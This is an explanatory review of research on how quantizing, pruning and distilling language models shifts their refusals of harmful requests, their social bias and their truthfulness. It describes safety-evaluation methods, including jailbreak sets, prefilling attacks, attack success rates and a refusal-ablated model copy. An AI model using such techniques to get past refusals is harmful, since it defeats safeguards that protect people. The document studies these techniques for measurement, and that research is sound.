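# Effects of quantization, pruning and distillation on language models' safety and value behaviors

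## How language models are compressed and how their safety is measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and what it writes depends on billions of stored numbers. People often shrink, or compress, a model to run it on a phone, a laptop or a cheaper server. They can store each number with fewer bits (quantization), delete some of the numbers (pruning), replace a large table of numbers with two thinner ones (low-rank factorization), or train a smaller model to imitate the large one (distillation).

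Developers usually run their safety tests before a model is compressed. Kaya (2026) writes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the evaluated model, often made by a third party with a single command. Such a copy takes up about a quarter of the space and is nearly as capable. Capability is usually all that anyone checks, so users have to assume that the model's other behaviors are unchanged. But nothing guarantees that compression preserves everything equally well, and a copy could keep nearly all of a model's abilities while losing some of its refusals or its resistance to stereotypes.

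A *compressed build* is a smaller copy of a model, made with one method and one set of settings. *Full precision* means the original 16-bit version that researchers compare it with.

### Weights, activations and the two stages of training

A language model's weights are numbers stored in large matrices. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a publicly downloadable chat model from Meta, has about eight billion of them. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) started with a 14.96 GiB file of these weights, stored at 16 bits each, and compressed it in thirteen ways. To answer a prompt, the program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and multiplies those lists by one weight matrix after another. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every prompt, while the weights stay the same. The final output is a probability for every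 token that could come next.

Training sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model gains most of its knowledge and fluency by learning to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text. In alignment training, developers use examples and ratings of good replies to adjust the weights until the model declines harmful requests and otherwise behaves as they intend. Both stages change the same weights, so the model's values are not stored separately where a compression tool could leave them untouched. Some researchers suspect that rounding the weights is most likely to damage the smaller adjustments made during alignment training.

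### Quantization

Four bits can represent only sixteen values. A 4-bit tool therefore lays a grid of sixteen evenly spaced points over the weights and moves each weight to the nearest point. In the notation that Kurt uses, a weight $w$ becomes a stored integer $q$, and the running model turns it back into an approximate weight $\hat w$:

$$q = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(w/s) + z,\; q_{\min},\; q_{\max}\big), \qquad \hat w = s\,(q - z)$$

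The scale $s$ is the distance between neighboring grid points. The zero-point $z$ shifts the grid when the weights are not centered on zero, and "clip" moves any value outside the grid to its nearest endpoint.

For example, the six weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.11, 0.04, −0.58 and 0.23 can be quantized with $z = 0$ and stored integers from −8 to 7. The largest weight should map to 7, so the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10.

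| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored integer | Weight after rounding | Rounding error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| −0.58 | −5.8 | −6 | −0.60 | −0.02 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 2 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

No error exceeds half a step (0.05), but the smallest weight rounds to zero. If the errors are spread evenly across a step of size $\Delta$, their variance is $\Delta^2/12$, and each additional bit cuts it to about a quarter.

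If the first weight were 2.80 instead, the scale would rise to 0.40. Then −0.58 would round to −0.40, 0.23 to 0.40, and both 0.11 and 0.04 to 0. One unusually large weight therefore makes rounding coarser for all the weights that share its scale. Tools limit this error by splitting each matrix into small groups, each with its own scale. The extra scales take up space. In Kaya's builds, 4-bit weights take up 4.5 bits each in groups of 64 and 5 bits each in groups of 32.

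The procedure in the table is *round-to-nearest*, which rounds each weight separately and needs no data. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that instead tries to preserve each layer's output. If $W$ is a layer's weights and $X$ is the inputs it receives on some sample text, the method searches for quantized weights $\hat W$ that make $\|WX - \hat W X\|^2$ small. It rounds the weights in sequence, adjusting the remaining ones after each step to offset the error. For example, if the weights 0.04 and 0.23 always receive the same input, together they multiply it by 0.27. Round-to-nearest changes them to 0.00 and 0.20, so their sum is 0.07 too low. GPTQ rounds 0.04 to zero, adds the lost 0.04 to the other weight, and rounds the resulting 0.27 to 0.30, for a total error of 0.03.

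On very large models, GPTQ can perform much better than round-to-nearest. Frantar and colleagues compressed OPT-175B, which has 175 billion weights, and measured its perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. The original model scored 8.34. At 4 bits, it scored 8.37 with GPTQ and 10.54 with round-to-nearest. At 3 bits, it scored 8.68 with GPTQ and about 7,300 with round-to-nearest, which means the round-to-nearest version had stopped working.

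GPTQ's sample text, called calibration data, consisted of 128 random passages from a web crawl, which were not selected to include harmful requests. GPTQ therefore preserves the layer outputs that ordinary web text produces, and preserves those that lead to a refusal only to the extent that they are similar. In their ethics statement, Frantar and colleagues called for a thorough study of how compression affects bias.

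AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) also needs calibration data, which it uses to find the small fraction of weights, around 1%, that matter far more than the rest. These are the weights that multiply large activations. AWQ scales them up by some factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged except for a smaller rounding error. For example, a weight of 0.04 that would otherwise round to 0 can be doubled to 0.08, which rounds to 0.10. Halving the input makes that an effective 0.05, so the error shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01.

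GGUF is a file format, and the many quantization schemes stored in it belong to llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers. The older scheme Q4_0 uses blocks of 32 weights with one scale each, as in the table above. The newer "K-quants" group 256 weights into a super-block, divide it into smaller groups, and quantize the groups' scales as well. The popular presets also mix precisions. According to the documentation of Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, a good mixture cuts the error a lot for slightly more bits. A "4-bit" preset can therefore average more than 4 bits per weight. For Q4_K_M, Kurt gives a figure of about 4.5, the documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists 4.89 for Llama-3.1-8B, and Kaya got 5.00 on smaller models. The *quantize* tool can also use an "importance matrix" computed from calibration data, so two files with the same preset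 in their names may hold different weights.

These are all post-training methods, which take hours at most and need no retraining. They mostly leave the activations at 16 bits, which is written W4A16 when the weights are 4-bit. In W8A8, both weights and activations are rounded to 8 bits.

### Pruning and low-rank factorization

Pruning sets weights to zero. The oldest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest ones. At 50% sparsity, it would set three of the six weights above to zero (0.04, 0.11 and 0.23). The rule doesn't account for the activations that the weights multiply. In large language models, a few activations are about 100 times larger than the typical one, and a small weight on one of these can matter more than a large weight on a small activation.

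Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, built a method called Wanda on this observation. It gives the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ the score

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2,$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the overall size of input $j$ on the calibration data (the square root of the sum of its squares). A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 50 scores 5. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 2 scores 1, so Wanda deletes the larger weight, where magnitude pruning would delete the smaller. Wanda ranks weights separately for each output and removes the same share from each. An earlier method, SparseGPT, also adjusts the surviving weights, much as GPTQ does.

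The zeros may fall anywhere (unstructured sparsity) or follow a pattern. In 2:4 sparsity, at most two of every four neighboring weights are nonzero, a pattern some Nvidia chips can use to run faster. The pattern lowers accuracy because sometimes three of the four neighbors matter. For LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023, Sun and colleagues report average accuracy over seven tasks of 60.0% before pruning. With half the weights removed, accuracy was 46.9% with magnitude pruning, 54.2% with Wanda, and 48.5% with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern. For the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2, accuracy barely changed with unstructured Wanda (67.1% to 67.0%). Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns or layers.

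Low-rank factorization replaces a weight matrix with the product of two smaller matrices, which keeps every input and output but passes the signal between them through fewer dimensions. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million weights, while the product of a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix and a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix needs only 8.4 million. The standard technique, truncated singular value decomposition, discards the components with the smallest singular values. This gives the closest approximation to the original matrix, in squared error, that a product of that size can achieve.

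### Distillation

Distillation trains a new set of weights. A student model reads the same text as its teacher, and training pushes the student's probabilities for the next token toward the teacher's. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the $N$ positions in the text:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{v} P_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid t)}{P_{\text{student}}(v \mid t)}$$

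Here $v$ runs over all possible tokens. The loss is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose that after the word "I" the teacher gives 90% to "can't" and 10% to "can", while the student gives them 60% and 40%. The loss at that position is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23.

People also call it "distillation" when they train the student on the text of the teacher's answers, which takes less compute. If the teacher wrote "can't", the student learns to make that token more likely. A single answer doesn't show that the teacher gave "can" a 10% chance, which the student could learn only from many answers to similar prompts.

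*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of seven compression methods, counts distillation as compression only when the student derives directly from the teacher. Nvidia's Minitron models meet this definition because engineers prune Llama-3.1-8B to about half its size and then train the pruned model to match the original. By contrast, DeepSeek made the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models by training existing Llama and Qwen models on answers that its R1 model had written, so those students began with behaviors they had not learned from R1.

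### How researchers measure behavior

Researchers give the original and compressed models the same prompts and score the replies, because nobody can read a model's values directly from its weights. Every number in this literature therefore measures behavior. Claims about values are inferred from those numbers, and how far such inferences are justified has to be assessed separately.

The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the *attack success rate* is the share that it carries out. The two may not add up to 100%, because a reply can also be gibberish. The requests can be direct, like those in AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions. They can also be jailbreaks, which are prompts that use a trick to get around refusal, like those in the large WildJailbreak collection. In a harsher test called prefilling, the researcher writes the first few words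 of a compliant reply and the model continues from there.

A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate, so researchers also need to measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, many with alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). WildJailbreak has 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

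Researchers then have to decide whether each reply is a refusal. The simplest way is to search for phrases like "I'm sorry". This fails when a reply apologizes and then complies, and it cannot work at all with prefilling, because the search checks the start of the reply, which the researcher wrote. Most recent studies use another language model to classify the replies. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, used Google's gemma3:12b as the judge, sorting replies into refusal or compliance, and had Claude Sonnet 4 label 11,470 items again. The two models agreed on 89.9% of them. The study also flags any build for which the phrase search and the judge differ by 20 points or more.

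Two models can agree and both be wrong, and comparisons with human labels give mixed results. Von Rad and colleagues checked their two automatic judges on 200 replies and found 97% agreement with human labels for GPT-4o and 91% for a smaller classifier. Kaya, the only human labeler in that study, agreed with the automatic judge on only 78%, 81% and 90% of replies from three small models under prefilling. For the model with the lowest agreement, the judge labeled 21% of replies harmful and Kaya labeled 38% harmful. This was mostly because replies were cut off at 128 tokens. Many ended just as they began to comply, and Kaya counted those as harmful while the judge tended not to. The 17-point gap is larger than many effects reported in this field, so an absolute refusal rate means little unless the study also reports its judge and length limit. Comparing two builds under the same judge is more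 reliable, though the judge can still understate the difference.

The most common test for social bias is BBQ, which describes two people from different social groups and asks, for example, which of them is bad with technology. In the ambiguous version, the text gives no clue, so the correct answer is "can't be determined". Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each answer option, so that long options are not at a disadvantage, and count the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. Other studies let the model write its answer and then search the text for a choice, but some replies don't contain one. Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, treat such replies as refusals, which count as wrong answers in their test of robustness to adversarial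 text but as safe answers in their privacy test. Under that rule, a compressed model too degraded to answer in the right format would appear more private.

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite answers based on popular misconceptions. In its common multiple-choice form (MC2), the score is the share of probability the model gives to the true answers.

Studies compare safety results with results on capability tests. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a reference text. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. MMLU consists of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and GSM8K consists of school math problems that take several written steps to solve. Kurt ran all three tests on builds of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The bits-per-weight figures below come from the llama.cpp documentation.

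| Build | Bits per weight | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | TruthfulQA MC2 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | 16.00 | 7.32 | 63.5 | 77.6 | 54.8 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.33 | 63.4 | 77.5 | 54.8 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 7.56 | 62.4 | 77.4 | 54.5 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 8.96 | 59.3 | 68.3 | 54.1 |

TruthfulQA scores may fall less than GSM8K scores under compression because the tests have different formats, so the gap doesn't show that truthfulness is more robust than arithmetic. GSM8K requires a long chain of correct tokens, while TruthfulQA MC2 only compares the probabilities of prewritten answers. Von Rad and colleagues suspect that format also affects comparisons between capability tests. In their pruned models, scores fell less on a hard science test than on mathematics, probably because the science test was multiple-choice.

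Studies often report a loss as *retention*, the compressed model's score as a percentage of the original's. When von Rad and colleagues removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda, its GSM8K score fell from 76.8% to 19.5%, a retention of 25%. Retention is misleading on tests where guessing earns points. With 2:4 pruning, the same model scored 27.6% on MMLU, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing, but its retention was 45%.

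Researchers also disagree about which tests measure safety. Kurt averages TruthfulQA with the capability scores, while Kadadekar counts it as a safety test. Kadadekar also counts BBQ as a safety test, but von Rad and colleagues treat it as part of "performance". Two studies can therefore disagree about whether safety outlasts capability partly because they classify the same benchmark differently.

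### Flips and net shift

Suppose that researchers send 100 harmful prompts to a model and to its compressed build, with these results:

| | Compressed build refuses | Compressed build complies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Original refuses** | 60 | 10 |
| **Original complies** | 10 | 20 |

Suppose a model and its compressed version each refuse 70 of 100 prompts. Their refusal rates are the same, but the compressed version answers 10 prompts that the original refuses and refuses 10 that the original answers. Each of these 20 changes is a *flip*. The *net shift* is the difference between the number of flips in each direction, divided by the number of prompts, which here is (10 − 10) / 100 = 0. *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on 4-bit computation for Ascend chips, calculates the change in accuracy the same way: the number of wrong answers that quantization corrects minus the number of correct answers it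 makes wrong, divided by the number of questions.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that, across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy moved by 2 points or less while up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. The flips in each direction roughly cancel, even though each question has only one right option and several wrong ones, because wrong answers are easier to change. They tend to have a smaller decision margin, which is the gap between a model's top answer and its runner-up. On MMLU, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5% of correct answers and 13% of incorrect ones.

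Perplexity hides changes in the same way, because better predictions of some tokens cancel worse predictions of others. Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2024) found in *Compressing LLMs* that models could lose much of their performance on knowledge-heavy tasks when only a quarter of their weights were pruned, and that perplexity did not reflect such changes.

There is less agreement about what flips show. Dutta and colleagues treat them as a measure of damage, reasoning that a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement for the original. Kaya is more cautious, with good reason. An 8-bit build, whose predictions on reference text were nearly identical to the original's, still changed the judged label on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts in the three models, with net shifts of about one point that chance could explain. Many replies are so close to the boundary between complying and refusing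 that almost any disturbance tips some of them each way. The net shift is therefore the right measure of whether compression has made a model more or less willing to help with harm, and an 8-bit build gives a sense of how much flipping can occur without such a change. Flips are still the right measure of whether the copy will treat a particular request as the original did.

The strength of the evidence for a net shift also depends on the flips. McNemar's test, which Kaya uses, leaves out the prompts on which both builds agree and checks whether the flips split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Twenty flips that split 10 to 10 are no evidence of a shift. If they had split 18 to 2, the refusal rate would have moved by 16 points, and coin tosses would produce a split that uneven about four times in ten thousand.

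## Refusal after the weights are quantized

Studies disagree on whether quantized chat models still refuse harmful requests. In 2024, the answer seemed to depend on the number of bits. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), a study of low-effort ways around refusal, found that models stayed safe when weights and activations both had 8 bits but tended to lose some safety when the weights had 4 bits, with a drop of 10.5% for Meta's Llama 3. In June 2026, two larger audits tested 4-bit AWQ builds. Kadadekar found that most of them refused much less than the originals, while Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found that most were at least as safe.

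### Large losses in AWQ and GPTQ builds

Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of a model and a storage format. The six models came from four families, and the largest had about seven billion weights. Each model had one baseline, and the other 45 builds were 34 GGUF files, ranging from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, five 4-bit AWQ builds and six 4-bit GPTQ builds. Kadadekar gave every build the same safety prompts, including jailbreaks and harmful requests from AdvBench, and the same ordinary tasks, such as summarizing and coding. The quality measures included BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare an answer with a reference answer.

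In nine quantized builds, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the baseline, so testing quality alone would not have revealed the drop in refusals.

| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
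| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine are among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. Two more of those 11, both made from Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost both quality and safety. The GGUF files did much better. The automatic judge found no change in refusal rate greater than 2.7 points in any Q4_K_M build, although that format is also nominally 4-bit.

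These losses are unlikely to be due to chance. They are all multiples of 1/220, so each rate probably comes from 220 prompts, which would make the smallest loss in the table a net change of 27 prompts. If about 40 replies changed, which would be typical of the 4-bit builds that Kaya tested, roughly 34 must have lowered the rate and 7 raised it. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur less than once in ten thousand times.

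How Kadadekar measured refusal is a bigger concern. The table includes a GPTQ build that lost 68.2 points, but the largest change in any GPTQ build was 51.4 points by the judge's scores. The table's figures therefore seem to come from the search for refusal phrases. The largest change for Q3_K_S was 8.2 points by the judge's scores, so the Q3_K_S build in the table would not have reached the 10-point threshold by that measure. Those scores still changed by more than 50 points in at least one AWQ build and one GPTQ build, so the choice of measure affects how large the problem is more than whether it exists.

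Differences in software may also confound the comparison. The GGUF files ran in Ollama, which uses llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in two other programs. The baselines seem to belong to the GGUF series, since Kadadekar counts seven levels in that series and only six are compressed. If so, every AWQ and GPTQ build was compared with a baseline that ran in a different program.

Small numerical differences between programs could not cause losses this large. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) ran two models at full precision in different programs. The models chose among fixed options, and only 0.25% to 0.67% of 2,400 decisions changed. But programs can also differ in how they format a prompt, which could matter much more. Rounding alone seems unlikely to raise a small model's BERTScore by 8 points, so something else may have changed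 too. Running the full-precision models in the same programs as the AWQ and GPTQ builds would settle this.

Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety across the builds of each model. All 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. That makes quality scores a poor substitute for safety tests, but it doesn't show that safety really falls as quality rises in any model. Each correlation comes from only a few builds, and if positive and negative signs were equally likely by chance, a pairing would have mixed signs across six models 31 times out of 32.

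Builds that refused less also tended to write longer refusals with more varied openings. Kadadekar combined four such features into a screening score. It flagged all nine builds in the table and a tenth borderline one, and rated 23 of the 45 builds as low-risk. But the features and cutoffs came from the same 45 builds, so nobody knows yet how well the score works on others.

### Little or no loss in most models

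Prasad and Pal tested nine chat models from six families at full precision, quantized to 8 bits with GPTQ, and quantized to 4 bits with AWQ. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token (at temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one). They collected about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations and had six language models judge them.

Seven of the nine models had the same or a lower attack success rate after 4-bit quantization. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. It was also the least safe model before quantization, and Prasad and Pal conclude that 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models.

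This conclusion depends heavily on one weak model. In Kaya's study, full-precision Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of jailbreaks, and quantization made it comply less often, so a model that starts with weak refusal won't necessarily get worse. The count of seven in nine is also limited evidence, because if each model were equally likely to become safer or less safe, at least seven of nine would become safer about 9% of the time. Gibberish or over-refusal can also lower an attack success rate.

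The audit also used a different method at each bit width, AWQ at 4 bits and GPTQ at 8. It has no 4-bit GPTQ builds to compare with Kadadekar's, which included the largest losses. Both audits tested 4-bit AWQ, but their results for it disagree.

Prasad and Pal found that sampling posed a greater risk. At temperature 1.0, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% for the most vulnerable models, even when the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Testing a model on a single reply at temperature 0 can therefore be misleading if people will run it at a higher temperature. Quantization and high temperature mostly did not worsen each other's effects.

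### The safest method depends on the model

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) applied several quantization methods to the same two models. AWQ rounds weights one at a time. QUIK does too, but leaves some important weights unrounded. QUIP# and AQLM replace small groups of weights with the closest entry in a stored list, which works better at very low bit widths.

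The researchers selected questions that GPT-4o predicted a model would decline, then removed poor ones by hand, leaving 1,067 prompts. Google's Gemma 2 27B classified each reply as safe or unsafe, and its labels matched those of human raters 92% of the time.

| Build | Llama-3.1-8B, safe replies (%) | Mistral-7B, safe replies (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
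| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QUIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |

Among the 4-bit methods, QUIK was the safest for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Depending on the model, an auditor who tested only QUIK could have concluded that 4-bit quantization is harmless or that it reduces safety by 8 points. For Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was safer than QUIP# at 4 bits.

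Five linguists also rated replies from some of the Llama builds, and judged 90.6% of the original's replies safe, compared with 78.8% of those from the 2-bit QUIP# build. About half of that 11.8-point drop came from harmful replies, which rose from 7.4% to 13.5%. Most of the rest came from gibberish and repeated text, which rose from 0.7% to 6.3%. The share of safe replies alone doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

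Kharinaev and colleagues later expanded their audit to 66 quantized variants and again found no method that was consistently safest. It included two methods of quantization-aware training, which trains a model further with rounded weights so that it can adapt to the rounding. The models produced this way were less safe than those produced by the four post-training quantization methods.

Refusal may weaken because of the extra training rather than the rounding. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* found that quantized models lose safety more easily than full-precision ones during further training, and *Q-resafe* (2025) found that the loss depends on the data used. Researchers could separate the two causes by training a full-precision copy on the same data and comparing it with the quantized one.

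### Two shifts in opposite directions

A small change in a refusal rate means little unless researchers know how much a harmless change to the weights would move it. Kaya therefore compared 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with both the original models and 8-bit builds. The main 4-bit builds use round-to-nearest quantization with groups of 64 weights, the default in mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting data for them, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

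Rerunning the original Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on 100 prompts produced identical text every time, so the program itself added no randomness. Under prefilling, only 8%, 35% and 7% of the 8-bit builds' replies matched the originals word for word, but the label flips nearly canceled, leaving net shifts of +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points. At 4 bits, about twice as many labels flipped as at 8 bits (18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%). The net shifts at 4 bits depend on whether those flips also canceled.

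Kaya tested this in two ways. In the *forced start*, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, taken from an edited copy of the same model that no longer refuses. In the *free start*, the model received one of 400 jailbreaks and wrote the whole reply itself. The table gives the net shifts under the automatic judge, and its last column gives over-refusal on WildJailbreak's harmless requests.

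| Model | Harmful replies, forced start (points) | Compliance with jailbreaks, free start (points) | Refusal of harmless requests in jailbreak style (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | −8.6 |

After quantization, Qwen2.5-3B continued 24.2% of the harmful replies that had been started for it, up from 18.0%. The label changed for replies to 101 prompts, 68 to harmful and 33 to harmless. When no reply had been started for it, the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer harmful requests than the original model (34.8%, down from 45.0%). It stopped complying with 54 prompts and began complying with 13. The 8-bit build showed no clear shift (−1.3 points). The 4-bit build also refused more of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, so its lower compliance wasn't simply due to better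 detection of harm.

The shift in Qwen2.5-3B has limited practical importance. Anyone who can prefill a reply on their own computer can also remove the model's safety training directly. Without a prefill, the 4-bit build complied with 4.3% of the same harmful requests, compared with 1.6% for the original, a statistically significant but small increase.

Kaya's own labels give a forced-start shift of +19.4 points, three times the judge's figure, but with an interval from +6.0 to +33.4. The labels covered every pair of replies on which the judge had given different verdicts and a sample of the others. Where the judge had called both replies harmless, 25 labeled pairs represented 393 prompts, so each pair counted for 2.8 points of the result. A net difference of about five of these pairs therefore accounts for most of the 19.4 points. The labels are much stronger evidence for the direction of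 the shift than for its size.

Qwen3-4B also changed more than "no significant shift" implies. Its 4-bit build complied with 3.8 points more jailbreaks, though the increase was no longer significant once Kaya corrected for the number of tests. Compliance also rose by 3.8 points on SORRY-Bench, a separate set of harmful requests, and the model refused fewer harmless requests. These results are secondary, but they all suggest that the model became somewhat more willing to answer.

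Kaya had first tried the free start on 200 other prompts, where compliance fell by 14.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B and rose by 10.0 in Qwen3-4B. On the new prompts, these effects shrank to 10.3 and 3.8 points. Effects that researchers select because they are large usually shrink when remeasured. The worst results in any audit of dozens of builds, including Kadadekar's, would probably shrink too.

A general loss of ability doesn't explain the shifts. Kaya measured how much less probability each build assigned to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. By this measure, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least of the three models, 0.038 nats (a unit of log-probability) per token against 0.144 for Qwen2.5-3B, yet its behavior shifted the most. Quantizing Qwen2.5-3B to MXFP4, a 4-bit format, caused a loss of 0.265 nats per token but left forced-start behavior almost unchanged (−0.7 points). Kaya didn't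 test knowledge or reasoning, so other measures of ability might match the shifts better.

### Matched perturbations

Refusal may be fragile, so that any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding would shift a given model's refusals in the same direction. Or the direction could depend on the particular pattern of rounding errors. Kaya distinguished between these explanations by changing the weights in other ways while keeping the size of the change the same.

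If $W$ is a weight matrix and $\hat W$ its rounded version, the rounding error is $E = \hat W - W$. Kaya built full-precision models with these weights:

- $W + E$ has the same values as the 4-bit build and checks that the method works.
- $W - E$ moves every weight equally far in the opposite direction.
- Three shuffled builds add the same errors but assign them to different weights within each group of 64.
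- Three Gaussian builds add random noise, scaled so that each row of the matrix changes by the same total amount as under rounding.
- $W + \tfrac{1}{2}E$ and $W + 2E$ halve and double the real error.

For the six weights in the earlier rounding example, most of these builds would look as follows.

| Build | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 | Weight 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
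| Original | 0.70 | −0.32 | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.58 | 0.23 |
| Rounded | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| Sign-reversed | 0.70 | −0.34 | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.56 | 0.26 |
| Shuffled (one example) | 0.67 | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.03 | −0.62 | 0.21 |
| Half error | 0.70 | −0.31 | 0.105 | 0.02 | −0.59 | 0.215 |
| Double error | 0.70 | −0.28 | 0.09 | −0.04 | −0.62 | 0.17 |

The rounded, sign-reversed and shuffled versions are all the same distance from the original, about 0.058 (the square root of the summed squared errors). If only the size of the change mattered, they should all affect refusal in the same way.

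A simple approximation gives a different prediction. For small changes, the shift $s$ in a model's compliance rate is roughly linear in the error:

$$s(E) \approx \sum_i g_i E_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the sensitivity of the rate to weight $i$. Reversing every error then reverses the shift, and halving every error halves it. A random pattern is equally likely to move the rate up or down, so many random patterns should average close to zero. Kaya ran all of these builds on the two combinations of model and test that had shown a clear shift.

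| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| $W + E$ at full precision | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Sign-reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three builds | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three builds | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

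The results mostly fit the linear prediction. The six random builds averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, far from the shifts in the real 4-bit builds. Reversing the error reversed the estimated shift in both models, and larger errors produced larger shifts. Neither sign-reversed build differed significantly from the original, but both differed clearly from the real 4-bit build.

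The sign-reversed build also makes it possible to split each shift into two parts:

$$s_{\text{odd}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[s(E) - s(-E)], \qquad s_{\text{even}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[s(E) + s(-E)]$$

The odd part of the shift changes sign when the error does, while the even part does not. For Qwen2.5-3B, the odd part is +4.6 points and the even part is +1.6. For Llama-3.2-3B, they are −7.0 and −3.3, so up to a third of Llama's shift might have occurred even if the errors had the opposite sign.

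Kaya concludes that both shifts depend on the specific rounding error. The data support this in the sense that neither the model nor the size of the change determines the direction of the shift, but they don't show that rounding errors affect refusal more than random noise does. One Gaussian build moved Llama-3.2-3B by +6.5 points and one shuffled build moved it by −7.3, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only where the real build had already shown a large shift, so the real error would look unusually powerful even if it were just one more random pattern. The real build had shown no clear shift for Qwen3-4B in the forced start. Kaya ran four of the controls there, and all four stayed within 1.1 points of the original.

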